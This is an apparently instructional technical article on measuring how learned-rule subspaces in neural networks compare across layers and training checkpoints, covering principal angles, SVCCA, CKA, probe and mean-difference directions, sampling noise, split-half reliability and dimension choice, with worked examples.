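# Comparing the subspaces of learned rules with principal angles, SVCCA and CKA across layers and training checkpoints

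## What is compared when two rules, layers or checkpoints are compared

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, such as a sentence or an image, every neuron produces a number, its activation, and each layer passes its activations to the next. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons (the weights) until the network does its task well. In the process, the network learns rules, which are regularities it can apply to new inputs, such as how to add two numbers or that a verb agrees with its subject.

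A rule often depends on only a few directions in a layer's activity. The rule's subspace is everything that can be reached by adding multiples of those directions. Researchers can compare it with the subspaces of other rules, or with that of the same rule later in training. Principal angles compare two subspaces directly, while canonical correlation analysis (often its variant SVCCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) usually compare whole layers. Each comparison can be summarised as a score between 0 and 1, but scores from different measures are not fully interchangeable.

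### A layer's activity as a table

Run n examples through a network and write down what the p neurons of one layer do. The result is an activation matrix, with one row per example and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, define a layer's representation as exactly this matrix, and a comparison of two representations uses the same inputs for both. Here is a layer with two neurons and four examples:

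| Example | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centred | Neuron 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

Centring subtracts each column's mean, here 5 and 4. This removes each neuron's constant baseline, which doesn't affect how the examples differ but can dominate a similarity score.

A direction in this layer is a vector of length 1, such as (1, 1)/√2, which points equally along both neurons. Its multiples form a line through the origin, which is a one-dimensional subspace. Researchers usually describe a larger subspace with an orthonormal basis, a set of unit vectors at right angles to one another whose combinations fill the subspace. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are an orthonormal basis of the whole plane, and so are the two neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any subspace of two or more dimensions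 has infinitely many such bases, so a sensible comparison of subspaces must not depend on which basis the researcher chose.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a basis from the data by writing the centred matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthonormal directions among the neurons, ordered by how widely the examples spread along them. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, measure that spread. Each column of U gives the examples' positions along one direction, rescaled so that the column has length 1. For the table above, the first direction is (1, 1)/√2 with singular value √32, and the second is (1, −1)/√2 with singular value √8. Squaring the singular values and dividing by the number of examples, four, gives variances of 8 and 2. The first direction therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the layer's variance, although each neuron accounts for only half. The first column of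 U is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates examples A and B from C and D. SVD is one of several ways to find directions, and the directions that carry a rule need not be the ones with the most variance.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one moment of training. Running the same examples through two checkpoints gives two activation matrices whose rows match by example and whose columns match by neuron index.

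### Neuron space and example space

The table can be read by rows, as n points in a p-dimensional neuron space with one point per example, or by columns, as p vectors in an n-dimensional example space with one vector per neuron. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the second reading. It treats a neuron as the list of its responses to a dataset, and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' lists span.

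An angle in neuron space measures something different from an angle in example space. In neuron space, the axes of neuron 1 and neuron 2 are always at 90 degrees. In example space, the same two neurons are the vectors (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1), whose cosine is 12/20 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Because both vectors are centred, this cosine is also their correlation. So if one rule used neuron 1 and another used neuron 2, their directions would not overlap, but their signals would have a correlation of 0.6. A different choice of examples could change the correlation to 0 or 0.9 without moving either axis.

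Principal angles between rule subspaces belong to neuron space. They need shared coordinates: the third entry of a vector in one subspace has to refer to the same thing as the third entry of a vector in the other. SVCCA and CKA work through the shared examples instead. SVCCA looks for combinations of neurons in each layer whose values rise and fall together over the examples. CKA first records how similar each pair of examples is within each representation, in a table known as a Gram matrix, and then compares the two tables. Neither method pairs up individual neurons, so the two layers may even have different widths. (Canonical correlations are themselves cosines of principal angles, but the subspaces in question lie in example space.)

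### Two questions

Whether two rules occupy separate subspaces matters to anyone who wants to edit or remove one rule without affecting the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines a version of this question in the language model Llama, using arithmetic on cyclic concepts such as months. The study computed the principal angles between the subspaces that carry each task's variables, layer by layer, and compared the average cosine with that of 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines whether recalling trained tasks and working out new ones happen in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

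The other question is whether one rule's subspace changes during training. *Capsule Lens* (2026) followed visual concepts through the training of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, at five depths and six checkpoints. The concepts' axes rotated substantially at every depth, measured from epoch 10 because a randomly initialised network has no meaningful concept axes. Some designs address both questions. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) measures the smallest principal angle between the subspaces of two quantities in a vision network, and repeats the measurement in each training state with the subspaces' dimensions held fixed.

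Principal angles suit the question of whether two rules in the same layer of the same checkpoint use separate subspaces, because both subspaces are in the same coordinates. A whole-layer SVCCA or CKA score cannot answer it, because both rules are in one activation matrix and there is no second matrix to compare it with. One could split the layer's activity into two matrices, one for each rule's subspace. Comparing them would measure how far the rules' signals correlate over the chosen examples, as with the 0.6 above, but would not show whether their directions overlap.

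Both kinds of measure can be used to test whether a rule has stayed put, but they test different things. Angles between the old and new subspaces show whether the rule still uses the same directions among the neurons. SVCCA shows how far the patterns over the examples have survived in the layer as a whole, and CKA does the same for the similarities between examples.

The two can change by different amounts in practice. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image classifier on twenty tasks in sequence, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks to keep it from forgetting them. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network. Accuracy on that task stayed high, but each image's activation vector became less and less similar to its earlier value. The similarities between images, compared by CKA, were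 much more stable. This would be expected if the code had largely rotated, but the experiment does not separate rotation from other kinds of change.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced networks with high CKA similarity but differently organised neurons. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and added to some of them a penalty that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. CKA averaged 0.976 both between a specialised network and an ordinary one and between two ordinary ones. Their own measure, which compares how the neurons are organised, fell from 0.958 between two ordinary networks to 0.502 between a specialised network and an ordinary one.

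### When coordinates are shared, and when they only look shared

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights have no useful shared coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, in the residual stream, the running sum to which each transformer layer adds its output. For each pair, he fitted the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's (orthogonal Procrustes). The fitted rotations were at an average distance of 31.99 from no rotation, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The cosine between a rule's direction in one copy and its direction in another is therefore close to meaningless before alignment.

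However, the individual axes are not quite arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single neurons across 12 language models and found an average correlation of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap appeared in every pair tested, but it is tiny, and the best rotation matched the models far better than the original axes did. Comparing rule subspaces across networks therefore still requires alignment.

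In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish measuring how similar two systems are on the same stimuli from bringing them into a shared space, where they can be compared more directly. SVCCA and CKA measure similarity, while a Procrustes fit builds the shared space in which neuron-space angles are meaningful.

Neurons keep their indices across checkpoints of a single run, so the angle between a rule's subspace at step 3,000 and at step 143,000 is well defined, but it can be hard to interpret. McCann found that the residual stream of one Pythia-70m run rotated considerably between those two steps, about half as far on the same scale as between separate copies. He tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features. It explained 91 per cent of the variance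 at its own checkpoint but did worse at the other than guessing the average activation. Undoing the rotation brought it back to 73 per cent, so most of the change, but not all, was a rotation of the whole frame. A large angle between a rule's old and new subspaces may therefore mean that the rule moved, or that the entire layer rotated and the rule with it.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) studies steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Most of these vectors also point in different directions at different layers, so the study compares two vectors within each layer and then averages the cosines. Averaging each vector over layers first would combine nearly orthogonal directions and destroy the relationship between the two.

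### Rotation, uniform scaling and invertible maps

A score is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation does not change the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA to this field, distinguishes three kinds of invariance for a score s(X, Y) between two activation matrices.

Invariance to rotation means that s(XQ, YR) = s(X, Y) for any orthogonal matrices Q and R. "Rotation" here includes reflections and reorderings of the neurons. Rotations preserve every distance and angle between examples, so the four points in the small table keep their arrangement and only their coordinates change. Invariance to uniform scaling means that multiplying all of a layer's activations by one positive number does not change s.

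Invariance to any invertible linear map is a much stronger condition. It requires s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for all invertible A and B, including maps that stretch some directions and squeeze others. In the small table, doubling the activity along (1, −1)/√2 alone raises the variance in that direction from 2 to 8, and the layer no longer has a dominant direction. But the columns still span the same subspace of example space, because each original column is a linear combination of the new ones.

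| Score | Separate rotations | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal angles between rule subspaces in neuron space | Changes, unless both subspaces undergo the same rotation | Unchanged | Changes |
| Canonical correlation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the method keeps the same directions |
| Linear CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |

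Researchers disagree about whether the strong invariance is desirable. Raghu and colleagues wanted it because it allows comparisons between layers and networks with no natural alignment, and because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible map without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to scale and that separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions are large, so a score that ignores scale discards meaningful information. They also prove that a score with this invariance cannot distinguish full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples.

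The argument for the strong invariance also implies that angles can change without any change in what the network computes. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted invertible maps into trained networks and cancelled them in the next layer's weights. In a small digit classifier, every prediction stayed the same, while the cosine between two examples' activations shifted by 0.13 on average. The angle between feature directions can change in the same way. If two rules lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), a map that keeps the first vector and sends the second to (1, 1) reduces the angle from 90 to 45 degrees without changing what the network computes, provided the next layer cancels the map. An angle between rule subspaces therefore depends on the coordinates that training gave the network. The network's input-output behaviour alone does not determine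 those coordinates, but they are not an arbitrary choice by the analyst, since further training acts on them.

### A rule that moves and a rule that disappears

Suppose a layer has twelve neurons. At an early checkpoint, neurons 1 to 10 carry ten signals that are unrelated to the rule and to one another, each with variance 1. Neuron 11 carries the rule's signal with variance 0.1, and neuron 12 is silent, with an activation of zero on every example. The layer's total variance is 10.1, of which the rule accounts for about 1 per cent. By a later checkpoint one of two things has happened:

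| Checkpoint | Neurons 1 to 10 | Neuron 11 | Neuron 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Ten unrelated signals, variance 1 each | The rule's signal, variance 0.1 | Silent |
| Later, MOVED | As before | Silent | The rule's signal, variance 0.1 |
| Later, ERASED | As before | A new unrelated signal, variance 0.1 | Silent |

The move swaps columns 11 and 12 of the activation matrix, which is a rotation of neuron space in the broad sense that includes reflections. If the next layer now takes its input from neuron 12 instead of neuron 11, the network applies the rule exactly as before. No rotation or other invertible map turns the early matrix into the ERASED one, because the layer no longer contains the rule's pattern over the examples. Yet the variance of each neuron is the same in the ERASED layer as in the early one, and differs only in the layer that still carries the rule.

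## Finding a rule's subspace and how uncertain it is

In the twelve-neuron layer, the rule was on neuron 11 by construction. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate a rule's directions from a finite number of examples. The result depends on the extraction method, the number of directions they keep (k), and which examples they use. Changing any of these can make a rule appear to have moved when it has not.

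### Five ways to extract a subspace

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Activations from two sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests | One direction |
| Linear probe | The same two labelled sets | One direction: the weights of a trained classifier |
| Principal components of condition averages | Activations labelled with several conditions, such as the numbers 1 to 30 | k directions, at most one fewer than there are conditions |
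| Task vectors | Activations labelled by task | One vector per task; K tasks span at most K − 1 dimensions |
| Distributed alignment search | The network itself, pairs of inputs, and a hypothesis that predicts the output after a swap | A subspace of dimension k |

A difference of class means is the average activation vector of one class minus that of the other. In the early twelve-neuron layer, it points along neuron 11 because the ten unrelated signals average out. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead keeps the directions of greatest variance. On this layer's raw activity, its first ten components would cover neurons 1 to 10 and leave out the rule.

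Applying PCA to averages avoids this. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* used images of dots that varied in number and in the proportion that were white. The researchers averaged the activations for each number over all proportions, then applied PCA to these averages to find the subspace for number.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* defines a task vector as the average activation during one task minus the average over all tasks. Other researchers use the term for a difference between two networks' weights. Task vectors span the same subspace as the full set of principal components of the task averages. PCA also orders the directions by variance, so the researcher can drop the weakest ones. With only two tasks, both methods give the line along the difference between the two task averages.

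A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the predicted classes, and researchers often treat it as the rule's direction. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, the weights of an unregularised logistic regression grow without limit, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out. The direction of w then approaches the one that gives the widest margin between the classes, and that direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Perfect separation is nearly always possible when a layer has more neurons than there are examples.

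None of these methods checks whether the network uses the directions it finds. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, builds that check into the search. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the network's intermediate steps. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for example, one hypothesised variable is the starting month in a question such as "what is two months after April?". DAS takes the activation h from this prompt and the activation h′ from another, such as "six months after October", and swaps in the part of h′ that lies in a candidate subspace:

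h_new = h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

The columns of R are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. If the subspace carries only the starting month, the model should now answer December, two months after October. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights frozen, to make the swaps produce the predicted answers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that do.

Geiger and colleagues use a toy network to explain why the search covers directions and not just single neurons. The network is meant to output "true" only when both of its inputs are true, and it does so when its score is above 0. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose the inputs are (false, true), and we copy in neuron 1's value from a run on (true, true). The answer should become "true", but the score only reaches −0.26. If we instead copy the value along the direction 20 degrees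 from neuron 1's axis, the score rises to 0.08 and the answer becomes "true".

### Why a probe and a mean difference disagree

A least-squares probe, which has the same direction as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), has a simple formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the class means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. For example, if two neurons have variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and a mean difference of (1, 0), the inverse covariance is the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), divided by 0.36, so w points along (1, −0.8). The cosine between w and the mean difference is 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees.

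Neuron 2 has the same average in both classes, so its activation alone doesn't help predict the label. The probe still gives it a weight of −0.8, because subtracting it cancels much of the noise it shares with neuron 1. This reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the weighted sum from 1 to 0.6, while the difference between the class averages stays at 1. If the classes are equally common and the noise is normally distributed, accuracy rises from 69 to 80 per cent.

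The mean difference is therefore the direction in which activity shifts when the label changes, while the probe is the best direction for reading off the label. The distinction matters when comparing checkpoints because, if further training removed the correlation between the two neurons and changed nothing else, the probe would turn by 39 degrees and the mean difference would not change.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue for the mean difference. They prepared images with and without a known feature, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the resulting change in activity as the true direction. On three datasets, the mean difference was closer to this direction than a probe's weights were in every convolutional layer of an image classifier, although the probe separated the classes better. This definition of the true direction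 favours the mean difference, but it is also the natural one for finding where a signal lies in the layer.

These methods can find nearly orthogonal directions in large models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that predicts whether the model will obey the system prompt (the developer's instructions) or the user when the two conflict. The mean difference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 at its best layer, the inverse-covariance formula 0.97, and a logistic probe 0.92. The average absolute cosine across layers was 0.296 between the inverse-covariance and logistic directions, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic direction, and 0.022 between the mean difference and the inverse-covariance direction. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. Estimation error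 may explain part of the disagreement, because inverting a large covariance matrix amplifies errors along the directions with the least variance.

A direction that separates outcomes accurately can still have little effect on behaviour. In steering tests on four of the conflicts, the inverse-covariance direction separated the outcomes best, but adding it to the model's activations raised obedience to the system prompt only from 13 to 16 per cent. Adding the average of four logistic probes raised it to 53 per cent.

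Methods agree much more closely on other signals. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine between logistic probes and mean differences for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model, where the two classes were harder to separate. Since agreement varies this much, a comparison between rules or checkpoints should use one method throughout, and ideally repeat the analysis with a second.

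### How noise imitates movement

Even one method gives different estimates on different samples. Suppose the true mean difference r has length δ = 1 in a layer with p = 4,096 dimensions. Within each class, each activation dimension varies independently with variance σ² = 0.25, and the researcher has N = 1,000 examples per class.

Each class average then has an error variance of σ²/N in every dimension, and the difference between two averages has twice that, 0.0005. Over 4,096 dimensions this adds up to 2.048, so the error's squared length is about twice the signal's.

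Now take two independent estimates, r + e₁ and r + e₂. The errors are unrelated to each other and to r, so the expected dot product is just δ² = 1. The expected squared length of each estimate is 1 + 2.048 = 3.048. Dividing one by the other gives

cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 2pσ²/N) = 1/3.048 ≈ 0.33

This is an angle of about 71 degrees between two estimates of a direction that has not changed. With so many dimensions, repeating the whole comparison on fresh examples would usually change the cosine by only about 0.01, so getting a similar value again doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 18,400 examples per class. The same noise pulls the cosine between the estimated directions of two different rules towards zero, which makes the rules look more separate than they are.

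This problem is less serious when the classes differ more. In the worked example, the difference is twice the noise's standard deviation in one dimension (δ/σ = 2). *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derived a similar formula and measured this ratio in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. The ratio was between 33 and 61 depending on the layer, and directions from separate halves of the prompts had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99. Noise is a minor problem for a contrast as strong as harmful against harmless, but it can dominate the comparison when a rule produces only a small difference.

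### The split-half ceiling

A researcher can measure this error without knowing δ or σ by dividing the examples at random into two halves, estimating the direction from each half, and taking the cosine between the two directions. The average cosine over many random divisions is the split-half agreement, s.

Each half has only half the data, so s understates the reliability of the full estimate. In the worked example, halves of 500 examples per class would give s ≈ 0.196. The Spearman–Brown formula, long used to assess psychological tests, corrects for this:

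g(s) = 2s/(1 + s)

Here g(0.196) ≈ 0.33, the cosine expected between two full samples. If a direction has not moved between two checkpoints with split-half agreements s₁ and s₂, the expected cosine is √(g(s₁)g(s₂)), called the split-half ceiling. Dividing the observed cosine by this ceiling gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the true directions. With a ceiling of 0.33, an observed cosine of 0.33 is no evidence of movement, while 0.20 suggests a true cosine of about 0.6. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses split-half agreement as the reference for a cosine between two different directions.

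The formula assumes independent errors, but if the researcher runs the same examples through both checkpoints, the two estimates share some of their error and their cosine can exceed the ceiling. Varshney also recommends measuring split-half agreement inside each version of a model, since one version may be noisier than the other. In that study, the refusal direction of a model stored at 4-bit precision had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. The uncorrected split-half agreement within the 4-bit model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. The direction had therefore rotated by more than noise would explain, despite the high cosine. At 8-bit precision the cosine was 0.9999, and the test detected no movement.

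Related examples should stay in the same half. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, estimated sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, with four pairs on each topic. They kept all the pairs on a topic in the same half, because splitting them would have inflated the agreement between the halves. Across four language models, agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Directions from mean differences were more reproducible than those from probe weights in all 23 comparisons.

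A classifier's accuracy cannot replace this check. In the Yoruba case with an agreement of 0.10, a probe predicted sentiment correctly 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fitted a direction that predicts which responses people prefer, once on 470 users and once on 471 others. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores on held-out pairs of responses had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen because the parts of a direction along which activity barely varies have little effect on the scores but count fully in the cosine.

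Unfinished optimisation can also cause error in trained directions. In the same study, fits from ten random seeds had an average cosine of 0.82 after 1,500 training steps and 0.9999 after 10,000. Repeating the fit with several seeds would reveal this problem, while split-half agreement alone could not separate it from sampling error.

High agreement does not guarantee that the direction represents the intended rule. In one Yoruba analysis, Said and colleagues found a direction with an agreement of 0.94, but its absolute cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997, so the method had reliably found sentence length instead of the intended rule.

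### The Davis–Kahan bound

When the subspace comes from PCA, a theorem limits how far sampling error can tilt it. Let Σ now be the true covariance matrix of the data that go into the PCA, and Σ̂ its estimate from the sample. The eigenvalues of Σ, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are the variances along the true principal directions. Let θ₁, …, θ_k be the principal angles between the true and the estimated subspace of the top k directions. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved that

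√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k) ≤ 2√k ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1})

The norm ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest error in the variance along any single direction. The error in the subspace is at most a multiple of the noise in the covariance, divided by the gap between the last variance kept and the first one dropped. The original 1970 theorem used a gap between true and estimated eigenvalues, which changes from sample to sample. The bound for the largest angle alone does not have the factor √k, and *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses this form.

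Suppose the true variances are 5, 3, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.1, and the noise ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is 0.2:

| k | Gap λ_k − λ_{k+1} | Bound on the sine of the largest angle | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 12° |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.21 | 12° |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 90° (no limit) |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 26° |

The third and fourth directions have almost the same variance, so a little noise can turn the third anywhere in the plane they span. With k = 3, the researcher keeps the third but not the fourth. Keeping both solves the problem because the plane is stable.

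The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error is often smaller. In one two-dimensional example from Yu and colleagues, the error is half the bound. The bound also depends on the true eigenvalues, which are unknown in practice, and the theorem does not cover probes or DAS. The bound is mainly useful here as a warning against placing the subspace's cutoff between two similar variances, while split-half agreement measures the size of the error.

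### Choosing the dimension k

A common way to choose k is to plot the variances in descending order (a scree plot) and look for an elbow where they level off, but often there isn't one. In *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, Chandak and Yun (2026) simulated 100 examples of 1,000 variables with 15 true dimensions, and the plot had no clear elbow. They propose splitting the data in two and choosing k by how well the subspaces from the two parts agree. Two versions of this criterion gave 12 and 14 in the simulation. They prove that an equal split is best, but also that splitting means a direction must stand out further from the noise for the method to recover it, so the method could miss a weak rule.

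Another option is to keep only the singular values above a fixed threshold. For an n-by-n matrix whose entries contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) recommends a threshold of (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.3√n σ. For large matrices, this threshold minimises the error in reconstructing the underlying matrix. But a direction can be too weak to help with reconstruction and still affect what the network does.

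DAS selects directions by their effect on behaviour, but in the standard version the researcher still has to set k. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tried every k from 1 to 8 for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and addition. The largest k tried usually gave the best result, so the chosen dimension may partly reflect where the search stopped. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the dimension during training using an adjustable mask over the rotated directions.

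No method for choosing k is fully reliable, so researchers should show their results for several values. Suppose a rule occupies the same plane at two checkpoints, with equal variance in every direction of the plane. With k = 1, PCA picks an arbitrary direction in the plane at each checkpoint, so the squared cosine between the two directions can be anything from 0 to 1. With k = 2, PCA recovers the whole plane, and the score, which is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, is close to 1. With k = 10, PCA adds eight noise directions that differ between checkpoints, and in a wide layer the score falls to about 2/10 even though the rule's plane hasn't changed. Plotting the score between checkpoints and the score between split halves of a single checkpoint's data against k would reveal the problem at k = 1 and k = 10, because the split halves would disagree there too.

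## Principal angles between two subspaces

Two lines through the origin form one angle. Describing how two planes are oriented relative to each other can take two angles, because the planes may coincide along one direction and diverge along another. In general, two k-dimensional subspaces have k such angles, called principal angles. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Knyazev, 2012) credits Jordan with introducing them in 1875.

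### The definition

Let A and B be two subspaces of the same neuron space. Among all unit vectors in A and all unit vectors in B, find the pair, u₁ and v₁, with the smallest angle between them. This is the first principal angle, θ₁. Now repeat the search using only vectors in A at right angles to u₁ and vectors in B at right angles to v₁, which gives u₂, v₂ and θ₂. Continue until one subspace has no directions left. In symbols, step i finds

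cos θᵢ = max u·v

over the unit vectors u in A at right angles to u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁ and the unit vectors v in B at right angles to v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁. The angles lie between 0 and 90 degrees, and they never decrease from one step to the next because each search has fewer vectors to choose from.

The uᵢ and vᵢ are the principal vectors. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) defines them by the property that each uᵢ is at right angles to every vⱼ other than its partner vᵢ. Comparing two k-dimensional subspaces therefore reduces to comparing k separate pairs of lines. The angles are unique, but the principal vectors may not be, since equal angles leave some freedom in choosing them.

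The number of zero angles is the number of dimensions that the subspaces share (*Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces*, 2019), and all the angles are 90 degrees only if the subspaces are orthogonal. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, show that any distance between two k-dimensional subspaces must be a function of their principal angles, provided that rotating the whole space doesn't change the distance. The full list of angles is therefore enough to compute any such distance, but condensing the list into one number can lose information.

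### Computing the angles

Nobody needs to carry out the search step by step. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, gave a method that finds all the angles at once:

1. Find an orthonormal basis of each subspace, and write the basis vectors as the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_B.
2. Multiply them to get M = Q_AᵀQ_B, the table of dot products between the two bases.
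3. Compute the singular values of M. These are the cosines of the principal angles, starting with the smallest angle.

To see why this works, write a unit vector in A as u = Q_A y, where y lists its coordinates in the basis. Because the basis is orthonormal, y also has length 1, and two vectors in A are at right angles exactly when their coordinate lists are. The same holds for v = Q_B z. The dot product becomes

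u·v = yᵀQ_AᵀQ_B z = yᵀMz

The largest value of yᵀMz over unit vectors y and z is the largest singular value of M. Maximizing again, with y and z each orthogonal to the previous ones, gives the next singular value, and so on. This is the search from the definition, written in coordinates.

Skipping the first step can produce nonsense. For example, let eᵢ be the unit vector along neuron i. The vectors e₁ and e₁ + e₂ span a plane but are not orthonormal. Using them directly to compare this plane with itself would give "cosines" of 2.62 and 0.38 instead of 1 and 1.

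Even with the first step, nearly parallel basis vectors make the angles sensitive to error. Björck and Golub showed that, for small errors, the change in any angle, in radians, is at most about √2 times the relative error in the matrix of spanning vectors times that matrix's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value). If both matrices contain errors, their contributions add. For a plane spanned by two probe directions with a cosine of 0.99, the condition number is about 14, so an error of 1 per cent could shift a principal angle by as much as 11 degrees. If the two directions were at right angles, the condition number would be 1 and the limit would be 0.8 degrees.

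SciPy's *subspace_angles* returns the angles in descending order, so its first entry is the largest angle, not θ₁. It compares the column spaces of its inputs, so passing in two centred activation matrices would compare subspaces of example space, where the cosines of the angles are canonical correlations.

### Why small angles need sines

For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is approximately 1 − θ²/2, so the cosine hardly changes near zero. The cosine of 10⁻⁹ differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, but double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The computer therefore stores exactly 1, and the computed angle is zero. In *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors*, a 2025 thesis on dynamical systems, the computed cosines of angles below 10⁻⁸ were typically identical.

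Björck and Golub's solution was to compute sines. Subtract from each basis vector of B its part in A, which leaves the matrix

G = Q_B − Q_A(Q_AᵀQ_B)

If B has no more dimensions than A, the singular values of G are the sines of the principal angles. Near zero, sin θ ≈ θ, so an angle of 10⁻⁹ gives a sine of 10⁻⁹, which a computer can store accurately. But the sine is flat near 90 degrees, so it loses accuracy there, as the cosine does near zero. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) therefore takes small angles from the sines and large ones from the cosines, and SciPy does the same. According to Knyazev in *subspace.m*, a replacement for MATLAB's built-in function, some versions of the built-in function failed for angles below 10⁻⁸ and later ones failed near 90 degrees.

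For rules in a neural network, sampling error is usually far larger than 10⁻⁸. But rounding matters more in bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used to store language model activations. Rounding a cosine to bfloat16 turns every angle below about 3.6 degrees into zero. Researchers can avoid this by converting the vectors to double precision before computing angles.

### One pair of planes, several verdicts

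Suppose one rule occupies the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂, and another rule occupies the plane spanned by e₁ and 0.5e₂ + 0.866e₃. Both bases are already orthonormal, and the table of dot products is

| | e₁ | 0.5e₂ + 0.866e₃ |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The common summaries of these two angles give quite different impressions:

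| Summary | Value | The conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 0° | The rules share a direction, so they are not separate |
| Largest angle | 60° | The rules differ substantially |
| Mean angle | 30° | The rules are fairly close |
| Mean cosine | (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 | The rules are mostly aligned |
| Projection overlap | (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 | The rules overlap by somewhat more than half |

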